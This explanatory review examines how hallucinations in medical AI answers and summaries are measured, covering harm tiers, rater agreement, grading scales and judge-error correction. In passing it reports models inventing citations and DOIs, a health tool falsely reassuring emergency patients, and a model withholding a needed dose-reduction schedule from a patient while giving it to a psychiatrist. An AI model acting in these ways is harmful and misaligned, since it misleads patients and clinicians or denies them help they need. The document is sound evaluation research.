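| Clinical: could alter treatment | Nonexistent treatment protocols, outdated clinical claims, incorrect numbers | 65 (13.0%) |
| Operational: could waste time or money | Nonexistent appliances | 98 (19.6%) |
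| Epistemic: makes the answer harder to check | Unverified citations, findings credited to the wrong person or study | 420 (84.0%) |
| Any hallucination | | 449 (89.8%) |

The tiers overlap because one answer can contain several kinds of error. Software did most of the coding. It counted a nonexistent protocol or appliance, or a false attribution, only if the question contained an invention, the answer had at least 500 characters, and the answer expressed no doubt. It found outdated claims by searching for four fixed text patterns, which matched one answer. It looked up citations in PubMed and CrossRef, a registry of publications, and counted an answer as hallucinated unless it could verify every citation.

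The software flagged 53 answers that contained several numerical claims but few or no verified citations. Allaf and Ozcan, both orthodontists, checked these without knowing which model had written them. They judged 9 incorrect and 36 acceptable but unsourced, and could not settle the other 8. Only the 9 incorrect answers went into the clinical tier. If the researchers had counted every flagged answer as wrong for lack of sources, they would have recorded 53 errors instead of 9.

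The models differed much more on the overall measure than on the clinical one:

| Model | Any hallucination | Any hallucination, ignoring failed lookups | Clinically consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently. That reading is generous, because only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places, and they were one percentage point apart to begin with. The middle column has the same order as the clinical one. The relative difference between the best and worst models doesn't shrink either, since Llama 3.3 had 1.4 times as many hallucinated answers as Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.6 times as many clinically consequential ones.

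Counting only the answers that could change treatment shrinks the absolute difference between the models from 27 percentage points to 6. A clinic that chose by the overall rate would have picked the same model, but it would have expected 27 fewer bad answers in every 100.

### Why citations dominate the overall rate

At least 231 of the 449 hallucinated answers had no fault except an unverified citation. Models that cite more therefore look worse. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, 48.9% of which were not in the databases, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, of which 15.8% were not in the databases.

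The formula for independent errors predicts at least one missing reference in 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers and in over 99.9% of Llama 3.3's. This prediction depends heavily on the number of citations per answer. If Claude Opus 4.5 had given 10.8 citations per answer with the same share missing, its predicted rate would have been 84%, although its treatment advice might be no worse.

Some of the unverified citations may also have been real. Seventy-eight answers were labeled as hallucinations only because a database request failed, so nobody knew whether the citation existed. These answers count toward the overall rate and outnumber those in the clinical tier.

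Nonexistent references were still a real problem. Allaf and Ozcan checked all 143 DOIs in the 69 answers in which the software could not verify any citations, and none of the DOIs existed. A false reference may not directly change a treatment, but it leaves the reader without a way to check the advice.

### How far the sevenfold gap depends on definitions

Allaf and Ozcan designed the tiers themselves, after their main analysis, and no clinician outside the team rated how harmful any answer was. The 13.0% is therefore the share of answers with a type of error that the two researchers consider clinically important. They tested how much their choice mattered by recalculating the result under six definitions:

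| What counts as clinically consequential | Answers | Hallucinated answers for each consequential one |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent protocols | 57 (11.4%) | 7.9 |
| The above and outdated claims | 58 (11.6%) | 7.7 |
| The above and incorrect numbers (the published definition) | 65 (13.0%) | 6.9 |
| The above and nonexistent appliances | 124 (24.8%) | 3.6 |
| The above and all flagged numerical claims | 165 (33.0%) | 2.7 |
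| Everything except answers with only a citation error | 218 (43.6%) | 2.1 |

A gap always remains, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers classify nonexistent appliances. They reasoned that looking for such an appliance only wastes time, but conceded that a clinician who plans treatment around one has made a clinical error. Moving these appliances into the clinical tier nearly halves the gap. Ignoring the failed lookups also reduces it, from 6.9 to 5.7 under the published definition.

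The overall rate depends just as much on the mix of questions. Of the 225 answers to questions with an invented element, 60 (26.7%) were clinically consequential, compared with 5 of the 275 answers (1.8%) to other questions. If 5% of the questions had contained an invented element, the overall rate would have been about 3% instead of 13%. Allaf and Ozcan describe their questions as a stress test and warn against treating the rates as typical of ordinary use.

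The type of invention also had a large effect on an answer's tier. Among the trick questions, 28 of 40 answers about skull measurements and biomechanics fell into the clinical tier, but none of the 40 about cases and landmark studies did. Under the coding rules, concepts, protocols and equations count as clinical, and most inventions in the first group were of these kinds. Those in the second group were citations, people or trials, which count as epistemic.

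However, the 1.8% for ordinary questions is probably too low. The rules can detect an invented protocol only if the question contains an invention. An answer that recommended the wrong treatment for a real problem would enter the clinical tier only if it included an incorrect number that the software had flagged, or matched one of the four patterns for outdated claims. The audit is good evidence that most of the counted hallucinations were citation problems, but it doesn't show how often the models gave dangerous advice.

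The study also can't establish which model was safest. Llama 3.3 gave a clinically consequential answer to six questions where Claude Opus 4.5 didn't, and the reverse never happened. That difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 100 questions, the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a real difference of six percentage points, and would have needed about 130 for an 80% chance.

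### Risky wording as a proxy for harm

Since expert ratings of harm are expensive, Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes an automatic score based on wording. A program searches an answer for words and phrases associated with risk, such as instructions to start or stop a drug, doses, warnings, and advice to seek urgent care. Each pattern has a weight that Doshi chose by hand. The score for an answer x is

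RSHS(x) = Σ w(p) · n(p, x) ÷ (1 + log(1 + |x|)),

where RSHS stands for Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score. The sum covers all patterns p, w(p) is the weight of a pattern, n(p, x) records whether it appears in the answer, and |x| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by a logarithm keeps long answers from scoring high just because they contain more words.

Doshi tested three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small, older models, on 200 invented patient questions. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and used urgent wording in 33.5%, compared with 2.5% and 2% for the middle-sized model. The smallest rarely used urgent wording, but 27.5% of its answers contained a warning or prohibition. Another small model, Phi-3-mini, had an average score of 0.36, and a tenth of its answers scored about 0.98 or higher. Scores rose substantially when the questions asked what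 to do or how to treat a problem at home.

These results show that the models use different language, but not that one is more dangerous. Doshi's questions include one from a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours and asks whether to wait it out at home. The following replies, to that patient and to one who takes the blood thinner warfarin, are invented. The scores use Doshi's weights, a natural logarithm and one token per word:

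| Reply | Matching patterns and weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to the ER immediately." | go to the ER (3.0), immediately (1.5) | 1.61 |
| "You can wait this out at home." | None | 0 |
| "Do not stop your warfarin." | do not (1.2), stop (1.2), warfarin (2.5) | 1.76 |
| "Stop your warfarin." | stop (1.2), warfarin (2.5) | 1.55 |

The reply that could kill the patient with chest tightness scores zero, and the correct reply scores 1.61. Telling a patient to keep taking warfarin also scores higher than telling them to stop, although stopping without medical advice can lead to a blood clot. Doshi gives the highest weight, 4.0, to advice against seeing a doctor, but mild reassurance doesn't match any pattern.

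Doshi states that the score doesn't measure medical correctness and may overestimate the risk of harmless text. The study also measures how similar an answer is to the question, to detect irrelevant advice. This can catch a random instruction about insulin, but not the reply about waiting at home, which is on topic.

False reassurance can be common. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. For example, it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. These answers were dangerous because they lacked the urgent wording that Doshi's score penalizes.

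Refusing to give details can also be harmful. In one scenario in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and can't get an appointment for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus gave a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded answers to a psychiatrist who described such a patient, but in none of the five to the patient. A schedule full of doses would score high on Doshi's scale, much higher than a refusal. Ten days is too short for a safe full taper, so the schedule carried some risk too.

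Gringras therefore scores harm from what an answer contains separately from harm from what it leaves out, with lower scores being better. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus on harmful content (0.09 against 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 3) and worse on harmful omissions (1.13 against 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 4). Part of GPT-5.2's omission score comes from empty answers, nearly all of which had reached the output limit, and Claude Opus scored the answers, including its own. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which model is better, but it is still useful to separate the two kinds of harm.

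A better test of harm is to ask clinicians what each recommendation would mean for a particular patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this in *First, do NOHARM* for 100 cases based on real requests from doctors for specialist advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm in the context of each case, so the same drug could be rated beneficial in one case and harmful in another. Depending on the AI system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, which a count of unsupported claims would not include.

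### Harm scores for discharge summaries

Summaries show the same problem. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) compared summaries written by GPT-4 Turbo and by doctors for 100 hospital stays. Two doctors checked each summary against the hospital notes without knowing who had written it. They rated each error, and the summary as a whole, for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means possible distress or inconvenience and 4 means possible permanent harm.

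| | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| All errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Mean harm score per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Mean harm score for the whole summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Errors with a harm score of 4 or more | 6 | 5 |

The model's summaries had slightly fewer hallucinations than the doctors', but the difference was not statistically significant. Its summaries contained twice as many omissions, and the reviewers rated them as more harmful overall. Ten of the 11 most serious errors were omissions, five by the model and five by the doctors. The other was an inaccuracy by the model. In many studies, inaccuracies would count as hallucinations, and by that broader definition the model had 1.16 hallucinations per summary and the doctors had 0.96.

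The harm score per error is also misleading on its own. The model's errors were as serious on average as the doctors', but it made 60% more of them. Multiplying errors per summary by the mean harm per error gives 3.9 for the model and 2.4 for the doctors. This comparison is rough because it assumes that four errors with a score of 1 are as bad as one with a score of 4. Both overall scores were low, and Williams and colleagues conclude that such summaries may be a viable option if a doctor reviews them first.

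Newer models had a similar pattern of errors in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 study of ward round records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.24 fabrications per record and doctors 0.28, a difference that was not statistically significant. But GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record, more than twice the doctors' 0.68.

Hallucinations can still be serious. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, examined 11 drafts that a commercial AI service had written at a hospital in Kyoto. They sorted the errors by type and into major and minor, as Asgari and colleagues had done. Nine of the 11 drafts contained at least one error, and 10 of the 19 hallucinations were major:

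| Type of hallucination | Total | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual, such as an old test result presented as current | 12 | 5 |
| Fabrication, such as a disease the patient doesn't have | 6 | 5 |
| Causality, a false link between two facts | 1 | 0 |

Fabrications were more often major than contextual errors were, so an error's seriousness may be related to whether it has any basis in the record, though the two are distinct. But each type accounted for five of the ten major errors. A contextual error such as an outdated test result has some basis in the record, so a lenient judge might accept it. If the judge accepted all the contextual errors, half of the major hallucinations would go uncounted.

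The sample has only 19 errors. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share that were major would run from about 32% to 73%. Nakano and Imura did all the rating themselves and settled disagreements by discussion. The errors were in drafts, which therapists had to correct before filing.

Nakano and Imura found only one omission, which was major, while Williams and colleagues found 175 in 100 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo. The method may explain the difference. The raters in Kyoto checked each statement in the draft against the patient's record, which is a good way to find unsupported statements but makes it easy to miss what the draft leaves out.

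## How reliable yes-or-no and graded judgements are

The best argument for binary labels is that people agree more easily on yes or no than on one of five grades, and a grade for support or harm is useful only if another competent judge would give a similar one. Yes-or-no questions also take less time to explain and answer, and results from different studies are easier to compare when they are all simple percentages. Many of the decisions that depend on an evaluation are also yes or no, such as whether a doctor signs a note or corrects it and whether a hospital buys a system.

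### Agreement on five levels and on three

Jin and colleagues compared agreement on a finer and a coarser scale while checking the training data for Med-V1, their small judge model. For each claim, annotators read the title and abstract of one article and chose a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | Strong agreement: the article clearly supports the claim |
| +1 | Partial agreement: the support is indirect or tentative |
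| 0 | Neutral: the article doesn't address the claim, says too little, or studied different patients, treatments or outcomes |
| −1 | Partial contradiction: the evidence against the claim is mixed or indirect |
| −2 | Strong contradiction: the article directly refutes the claim |

Three annotators with biomedical training scored 100 claims independently, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus score for each claim. Jin and colleagues counted how often each annotator's original score matched the consensus. They then merged the scores into three levels (agreement, neutral and contradiction) and counted again. The last two columns are estimates that correct for chance:

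| Annotator | Matches, five levels | Matches, three levels | Corrected, five levels | Corrected, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 57 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 69 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The correction matters because two people who choose at random will match more often when they have fewer options. The formula is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

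so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the annotators used the scores in the same proportions as Med-V1's full training set, chance agreement was about 25% with five levels and 34% with three. Agreement still improves after the correction, although not by much for Annotator 3.

However, most of the mismatches remained after the merging. Annotator 1 differed from the consensus on 46 claims on the five-level scale and on 27 on the three-level scale. Those 27 disagreements were about whether the article supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither (neutral). A yes-or-no label for support would hide disagreements between neutral and contradiction, but not those about whether the article supported the claim.

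One claim from a dataset that Jin and colleagues used to test Med-V1 shows how such disagreements arise. The claim is that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the cited article covers only two of them. The claim is labelled "neutral" in the answer key, whereas Med-V1 labelled it "partial agreement", which the researchers considered defensible. Under a lenient cut, which counts partial agreement as support, Med-V1's label makes the claim supported even though the answer key makes it a hallucination.

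### Why lower agreement can come with more information

Jin and colleagues merged the scores into three levels after annotation, so the annotators never answered a three-level question. The higher agreement is therefore a reason to report merged results, but not to collect only three-level scores.

An invented example shows what the extra levels can add. Two doctors score ten claims from each of two models, and every score is +1 or +2:

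| | Model A: claims scored +2 | Model A: mean score | Model B: claims scored +2 | Model B: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 8 of 10 | 1.8 | 2 of 10 | 1.2 |
| Doctor 2 | 7 of 10 | 1.7 | 3 of 10 | 1.3 |

If the two doctors never pick the same claim for the less common score, they disagree on five of the ten claims for each model, so their exact agreement is only 50%. Yet both can still see that Model A's claims have better support. With a lenient yes-or-no label, both doctors would accept all 20 claims. They would agree perfectly, but their labels would no longer show the difference between the models. The extra levels help only if the choice between +1 and +2 is at least partly related to the evidence, since random choices would just add noise.

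Exact agreement also treats all disagreements alike. If one judge chooses +2, it makes no difference whether the other chooses +1 or −2. Weighted agreement penalizes larger disagreements more. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two scores, so it is 1 for a one-step disagreement and 16 for a four-step disagreement. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this heavier penalty for larger disagreements as its reason for using a quadratic-weighted measure with scores from 1 to 5.

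A simpler option is to report how often annotators' scores were within one point of each other. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated a model's descriptions of the legal issues in court judgments. On one of the five-point scales, they gave the same score 64.3% of the time and were within one point 92.9% of the time. Reporting only the first figure would make the ratings look much less reliable than they were.

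Quadratic weights give a disagreement between 0 and +1 the same penalty as one between +1 and +2, but only the first affects whether Jin and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated. Two judges could therefore have excellent weighted agreement and still produce quite different hallucination rates.

### Experiments with different scales

*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) reports high binary scores that gave little information. Two clinicians and three model judges rated vignettes, short invented descriptions of psychiatric patients, which language models had written either from a full structured specification or without one. On yes-or-no items based on the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, nearly every vignette passed with or without the specification. On graded items, the clinicians' mean score for clarity fell from 2.88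 with the specification to 2.30 without it, and their mean score for importance from 2.94 to 2.23. The model judges' scores differed much less, and their clarity scores rose slightly without the specification. But the two kinds of item covered different things, and the paper attributes the uninformative yes-or-no scores to the breadth of the diagnostic criteria, so the yes-or-no format may not be the main problem.

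*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares rating schemes more directly, using answers to patients' questions. Six physicians rated 300 answers, with three physicians for each, on a five-point scale. They sometimes rated a whole answer and sometimes single sentences. The researchers merged the five points into three because they found that distinctions such as "agree" versus "partially agree" added variability without adding value. They also turned the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict for each answer. An answer failed on correctness if any rated sentence was incorrect.

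For correctness, chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 when the physicians rated whole answers on three levels, and about 0.9 with both the three-level sentence ratings and the yes-or-no verdicts. Almost all of the improvement came from judging smaller units rather than from reducing three levels to two. Compared with ratings of whole answers, the yes-or-no verdicts lowered agreement between the physicians and a model judge, GPT-4o, on correctness, relevance, and whether the answer communicated risks.

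Experiments outside medicine don't show that fewer levels are always better either. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human and average model scores (maximum 1) was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the study tested the scales' range more than their number of levels, and it did not include a binary scale.

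*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used people's toxicity ratings to train a model to be less toxic. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on binary ones, so the five-point ratings must have contained useful information that the binary ones lost, at least for that purpose.

The best evidence against graded scales concerns model judges. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) tested how three families of commercial models scored clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for dementia. All the models gave too many scores near the middle of the scale and made their worst errors at the extremes. If a judge of medical claims did the same, it would grade contradictions as partly supported and clear support as doubtful. A binary scale avoids this problem because it has no middle.

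### Cost, comparability and decisions

Binary labels save little time, because most of the work is reading the source. In the study by Chung and colleagues, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements against hospital notes. Three clinicians checked each statement, so a verdict took about two and a half minutes on average. Choosing from two options instead of three would have saved only a few seconds of that. The number of units to rate affects the time much more. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians took 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate six of its sentences. Rating only three sentences cut the time to about that of a whole answer, with similar agreement.

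Two similar percentages may not be comparable, because the studies behind them can use different sources, cutoffs and units. The choice of judge can also change the result, even when everything else is the same. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three model judges labeled the treatment advice in medical answers using identical instructions. Their rates differed significantly, and the Llama judge accepted nearly every answer on two of the three questions.

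Accurate judges can still produce different error rates. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models, given the correct answers, judge whether 600 answers to very difficult exam questions were correct. The verdicts were 96.5% accurate on average, but that figure is somewhat circular because the researchers used the judges' own majority verdict as the truth for the 553 answers on which at least 90% of the judge setups agreed. Leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes that consisted of accepting a wrong answer, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. If two judges with 96.5% accuracy differed by that much, their verdicts on the same answers would produce error rates about four percentage points apart.

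In a separate task, the same ten models rated how toxic or how positive sentences were. Measured on a seven-point scale, their average error was 0.44 points when they rated on fine scales, such as 0 to 100, and 0.55 points when they used coarser ones. Because the two tasks differed, the study can't show whether yes-or-no or graded judgments are more reliable. In both tasks, the results varied more with the choice of model than with any other part of the judge's design.

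Someone eventually has to set a cutoff between safe and unsafe text, but it doesn't have to be the judge. *MedVAL* (2025), a method for checking medical text, uses four levels of risk. Physicians agreed well on these levels, scoring 0.848 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Text at level 2 is probably safe to use with minimal oversight, while text at level 3 needs human review, so a cutoff between the two gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. A more cautious hospital could set a lower cutoff. A binary label is enough if everyone already agrees on the cutoff and nobody will need a different one.

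### Agreement when nearly all ratings are the same

Errors are often rare, which makes agreement hard to measure. Partly for this reason, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, report agreement figures that seem to contradict each other. They had Llama-70B-Instruct write 5,543 questions with answers, each based on a textbook passage given to the model. Medically trained annotators checked the items, rated their relevance to general practice from 1 to 5, and flagged problems.

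Colelough and colleagues counted 1,090 items (19.7%) as hallucinated. Their broad definition includes irrelevant answers and failures to follow instructions. The annotators disputed 461 items and left comments on 641. These total 1,102, so the rate seems to include almost every item that drew a dispute or a comment. Counting only the disputed items would give a rate of 8.3%.

To measure agreement, the researchers used two versions of kappa, which is the chance-corrected formula from the Med-V1 example. Cohen's kappa compares two judges and calculates chance agreement from how often each of them uses each label. Fleiss' kappa works with any number of judges and uses the proportions of all their ratings combined. Colelough and colleagues gave Cohen's kappa quadratic weights but left Fleiss' kappa unweighted:

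| Ratings | Items with two ratings | Disagreements | Exact agreement | Mean weighted Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, true/false questions | 367 | 27 | 92.6% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Validity, short-answer questions | 410 | 15 | 96.3% | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| Validity, all five formats rated | 1,679 | 69 | 95.9% | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Relevance, all seven formats | 2,501 | 72 | 97.1% | 0.94 | 0.015 |

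The annotators disagreed about true/false questions twice as often as about short-answer ones, yet Fleiss' kappa is 0.84 for the true/false questions and slightly below zero for the short-answer ones. This is because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is higher when ratings vary less. For the true/false questions, the figures imply a chance agreement of about 54%, equivalent to two labels split roughly 64 to 36. For the short-answer questions, nearly all the ratings must have been the same, so chance agreement was about 96%.

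The relevance ratings were also very skewed, with 5,476 of the 5,543 items receiving a 5. If one annotator gave a 5 and the other a lower score in each of the 72 disagreements, and all the other ratings were 5s, then 98.6% of the ratings were 5s. Two annotators giving 5s at random at that rate would both give a 5 97.1% of the time. The actual agreement was also 97.1%, so kappa would be about zero.

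A kappa of zero here means the annotators didn't agree on which items were less relevant. It doesn't mean they were careless, since they gave the same score to 97% of the items.

Skewed ratings explain the low values of Fleiss' kappa but make the high values of the weighted kappa more puzzling. In the example with 72 disagreements, a quadratic-weighted kappa calculated from all the ratings together would also be about zero. Colelough and colleagues instead averaged the kappas of pairs of annotators. This is only a guess, but many pairs may have given only 5s, which makes kappa undefined, and the average would be high if the software counted those pairs as perfect. Whatever the explanation, the number of disagreements is more informative than either the 0.92, which should not reassure readers much, or the 0.23, which should not alarm them.

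*From Judgments to Issues* likewise warns that kappa is unstable when most items get the same rating, and it relies on Gwet's AC2, which skewed ratings affect less. Chung and colleagues used the related AC1 and, more usefully, also looked separately at claims that any clinician had rejected. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of all claims from model-written summaries, with an AC1 of 0.88. Among claims that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported, agreement was 34.0% and AC1 was 0.09. Some of this drop comes from the selection, which leaves out every claim that all three clinicians accepted. But agreement would still have been high if the clinicians had usually rejected the same claims. They often disagreed about which claims were unsupported, even though they agreed that most were supported.

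### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Even a very accurate judge can badly misstate a low hallucination rate. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of hallucinated sentences that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of sentences without a hallucination that it does not flag.

Suppose the true rate is 1.47%, the figure from Asgari and colleagues' clinical notes, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In 10,000 sentences, the judge would produce these results:

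| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 132 | 15 | 147 |
| Not hallucinated | 197 | 9,656 | 9,853 |
| Total | 329 | 9,671 | 10,000 |

The measured rate is 329 in 10,000, or 3.3%, more than twice the true rate. Only 132 of the 329 flags are correct, a precision of 40%. The judge rarely flags a good sentence, but good sentences outnumber hallucinated ones 67 to 1, so it still produces more false flags than correct ones.

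An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards to the true rate. Let θ be the true rate, p the measured rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The measured rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

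With the numbers from the example, θ = (0.0329 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0129 ÷ 0.88, or 1.47%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to model judges. In practice, nobody knows the true sensitivity and specificity, so the evaluator estimates them from a calibration set, a sample that people have also labeled.

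Another advantage of binary labels is that this correction needs only two numbers about the judge. With four grades, an evaluator would have to estimate twelve, one for how often the judge mistakes each grade for each of the others.

The same judge can have a very different precision on a test with many planted errors:

| True rate | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
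| 1.47% | 3.3% | 40% |

Precision depends on how common hallucinations are, so a figure from a test set applies only where they are about as common as in that set. For example, a hospital can't use *CuraView*'s precision on summaries with generated errors to work out what share of flags would be right in its own summaries. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the rate in this way, but they can change if generated errors are easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

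When errors are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to small mistakes in the estimate of the judge's specificity. At a measured rate of 3.3%, assuming a specificity of 97% instead of 98% lowers the estimated true rate from 1.47% to about 0.3%, while assuming 99% raises it to 2.6%. To estimate specificity to within about one percentage point, the evaluator would need several hundred good sentences in the calibration set.

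Many calibration sets are smaller than that. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. A judge with that specificity flags 3.2% of items even when there is nothing to find. If the measured rate is lower than that, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero. With so few pairs, the real false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 9%, so a calibration set of this size would be nearly useless for measuring a hallucination rate of 1.47%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals. They also resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper are not independent.

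Low sensitivity causes the opposite error. The model judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, detected only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one set of conversations, it reported no defects. A zero from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate, and the formula can't correct it, because zero multiplied by a correction factor is still zero.

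*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies two further problems. The estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. An evaluator who uses one calibration set for several models must also assume the judge is equally accurate with all of them. If one model's hallucinations are subtler, the judge will miss more of them, and the correction will make that model look better than it is.

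### MedHallu and the "not sure" option

*MedHallu*, an early benchmark for detecting medical hallucinations, shows how a binary test can hide differences in difficulty. Pandit and colleagues took 10,000 questions with their correct answers from a dataset based on medical research papers. For each question, they had a model write a false answer about as long as the correct one. Three other models then tried to pick the correct answer from each pair without seeing the source. The researchers labelled a false answer hard if all three models picked it, medium if two did, and easy if one did.

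GPT-4o was the best detector in the study. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, depended heavily on the difficulty of the answers and on whether it could read the source:

| Difficulty | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.844 | 0.947 |
| Medium | 0.758 | 0.880 |
| Hard | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| All | 0.737 | 0.877 |

These difficulty levels are based on what fooled three particular models. One of them, GPT-4o mini, was also among the detectors that Pandit and colleagues tested, so its low score on hard answers (0.446 without the source) partly reflects how they chose those answers. Detection also varied with the type of error. Qwen2-7B, another small model, detected 77% of fabricated evidence but only 54% of answers with missing information. The models are now old, and their scores don't indicate how well current ones would do.

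Precision on such a benchmark also doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because it depends on how many of the answers are false. When given the source, GPT-4o had a precision of 88%. If half the answers in the test were false, its scores imply that it caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged about 12% of the correct ones. If only 1.47% of answers were false, about one in ten flags from a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

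Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure" instead of forcing them to choose yes or no. These results are without the source:

| Model | F1, forced to choose | F1, "not sure" allowed | Precision, forced to choose | Precision, "not sure" allowed | Share answered yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.795 | 0.724 | 0.796 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 28% |
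| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.693 | 0.737 | 0.946 | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 0.619 | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.491 | 70% |

The gains for GPT-4o and the two Qwen models are less impressive than they look, because these models declined to judge between half and three-quarters of the answers. If the scores cover only the answers they did judge, those were probably the easier ones. Declining to judge can still be useful in a hospital, where a doctor could check the remaining answers. But a hallucination rate based only on the answers GPT-4o judged would leave out two-thirds of all the answers, including many of the most difficult.

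GPT-4o mini rarely used the new option, yet its precision fell by ten points and its recall, inferred from its F1 score, rose from about 50% to 66%. Adding a third answer to the instructions apparently made it more likely to call something a hallucination. The wording of the question can therefore change a judge's cutoff even when the definition of a hallucination stays the same.

A judge may also fail to abstain when it should. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared model judges with a panel of physicians. The strongest models agreed with the panel nearly as well as an individual physician did, but rarely abstained.

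## How results can be reported without losing the detail

Suppose two AI scribes, System A and System B, each write 100 clinical notes with ten claims in every note. A model judge grades how well the transcript supports each claim. Clinicians check every claim that the judge considers unsupported or contradicted, look for omissions, and decide which errors are major, meaning that they could change the patient's care. They confirm 20 unsupported claims for each system, so both have a rate of 2%. A fuller report would start with the counts behind that rate:

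| Degree of support | System A: claims (major errors) | System B: claims (major errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 900 | 940 |
| Partial | 80 (2) | 40 (3) |
| None | 17 (1) | 8 (3) |
| Contradiction | 3 (1) | 12 (9) |

It would then add what the claims alone can't show:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or contradicted claims | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
| 95% interval, allowing for clustering | 1.1% to 2.9% | 0.3% to 3.7% |
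| Notes with at least one such claim | 18 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
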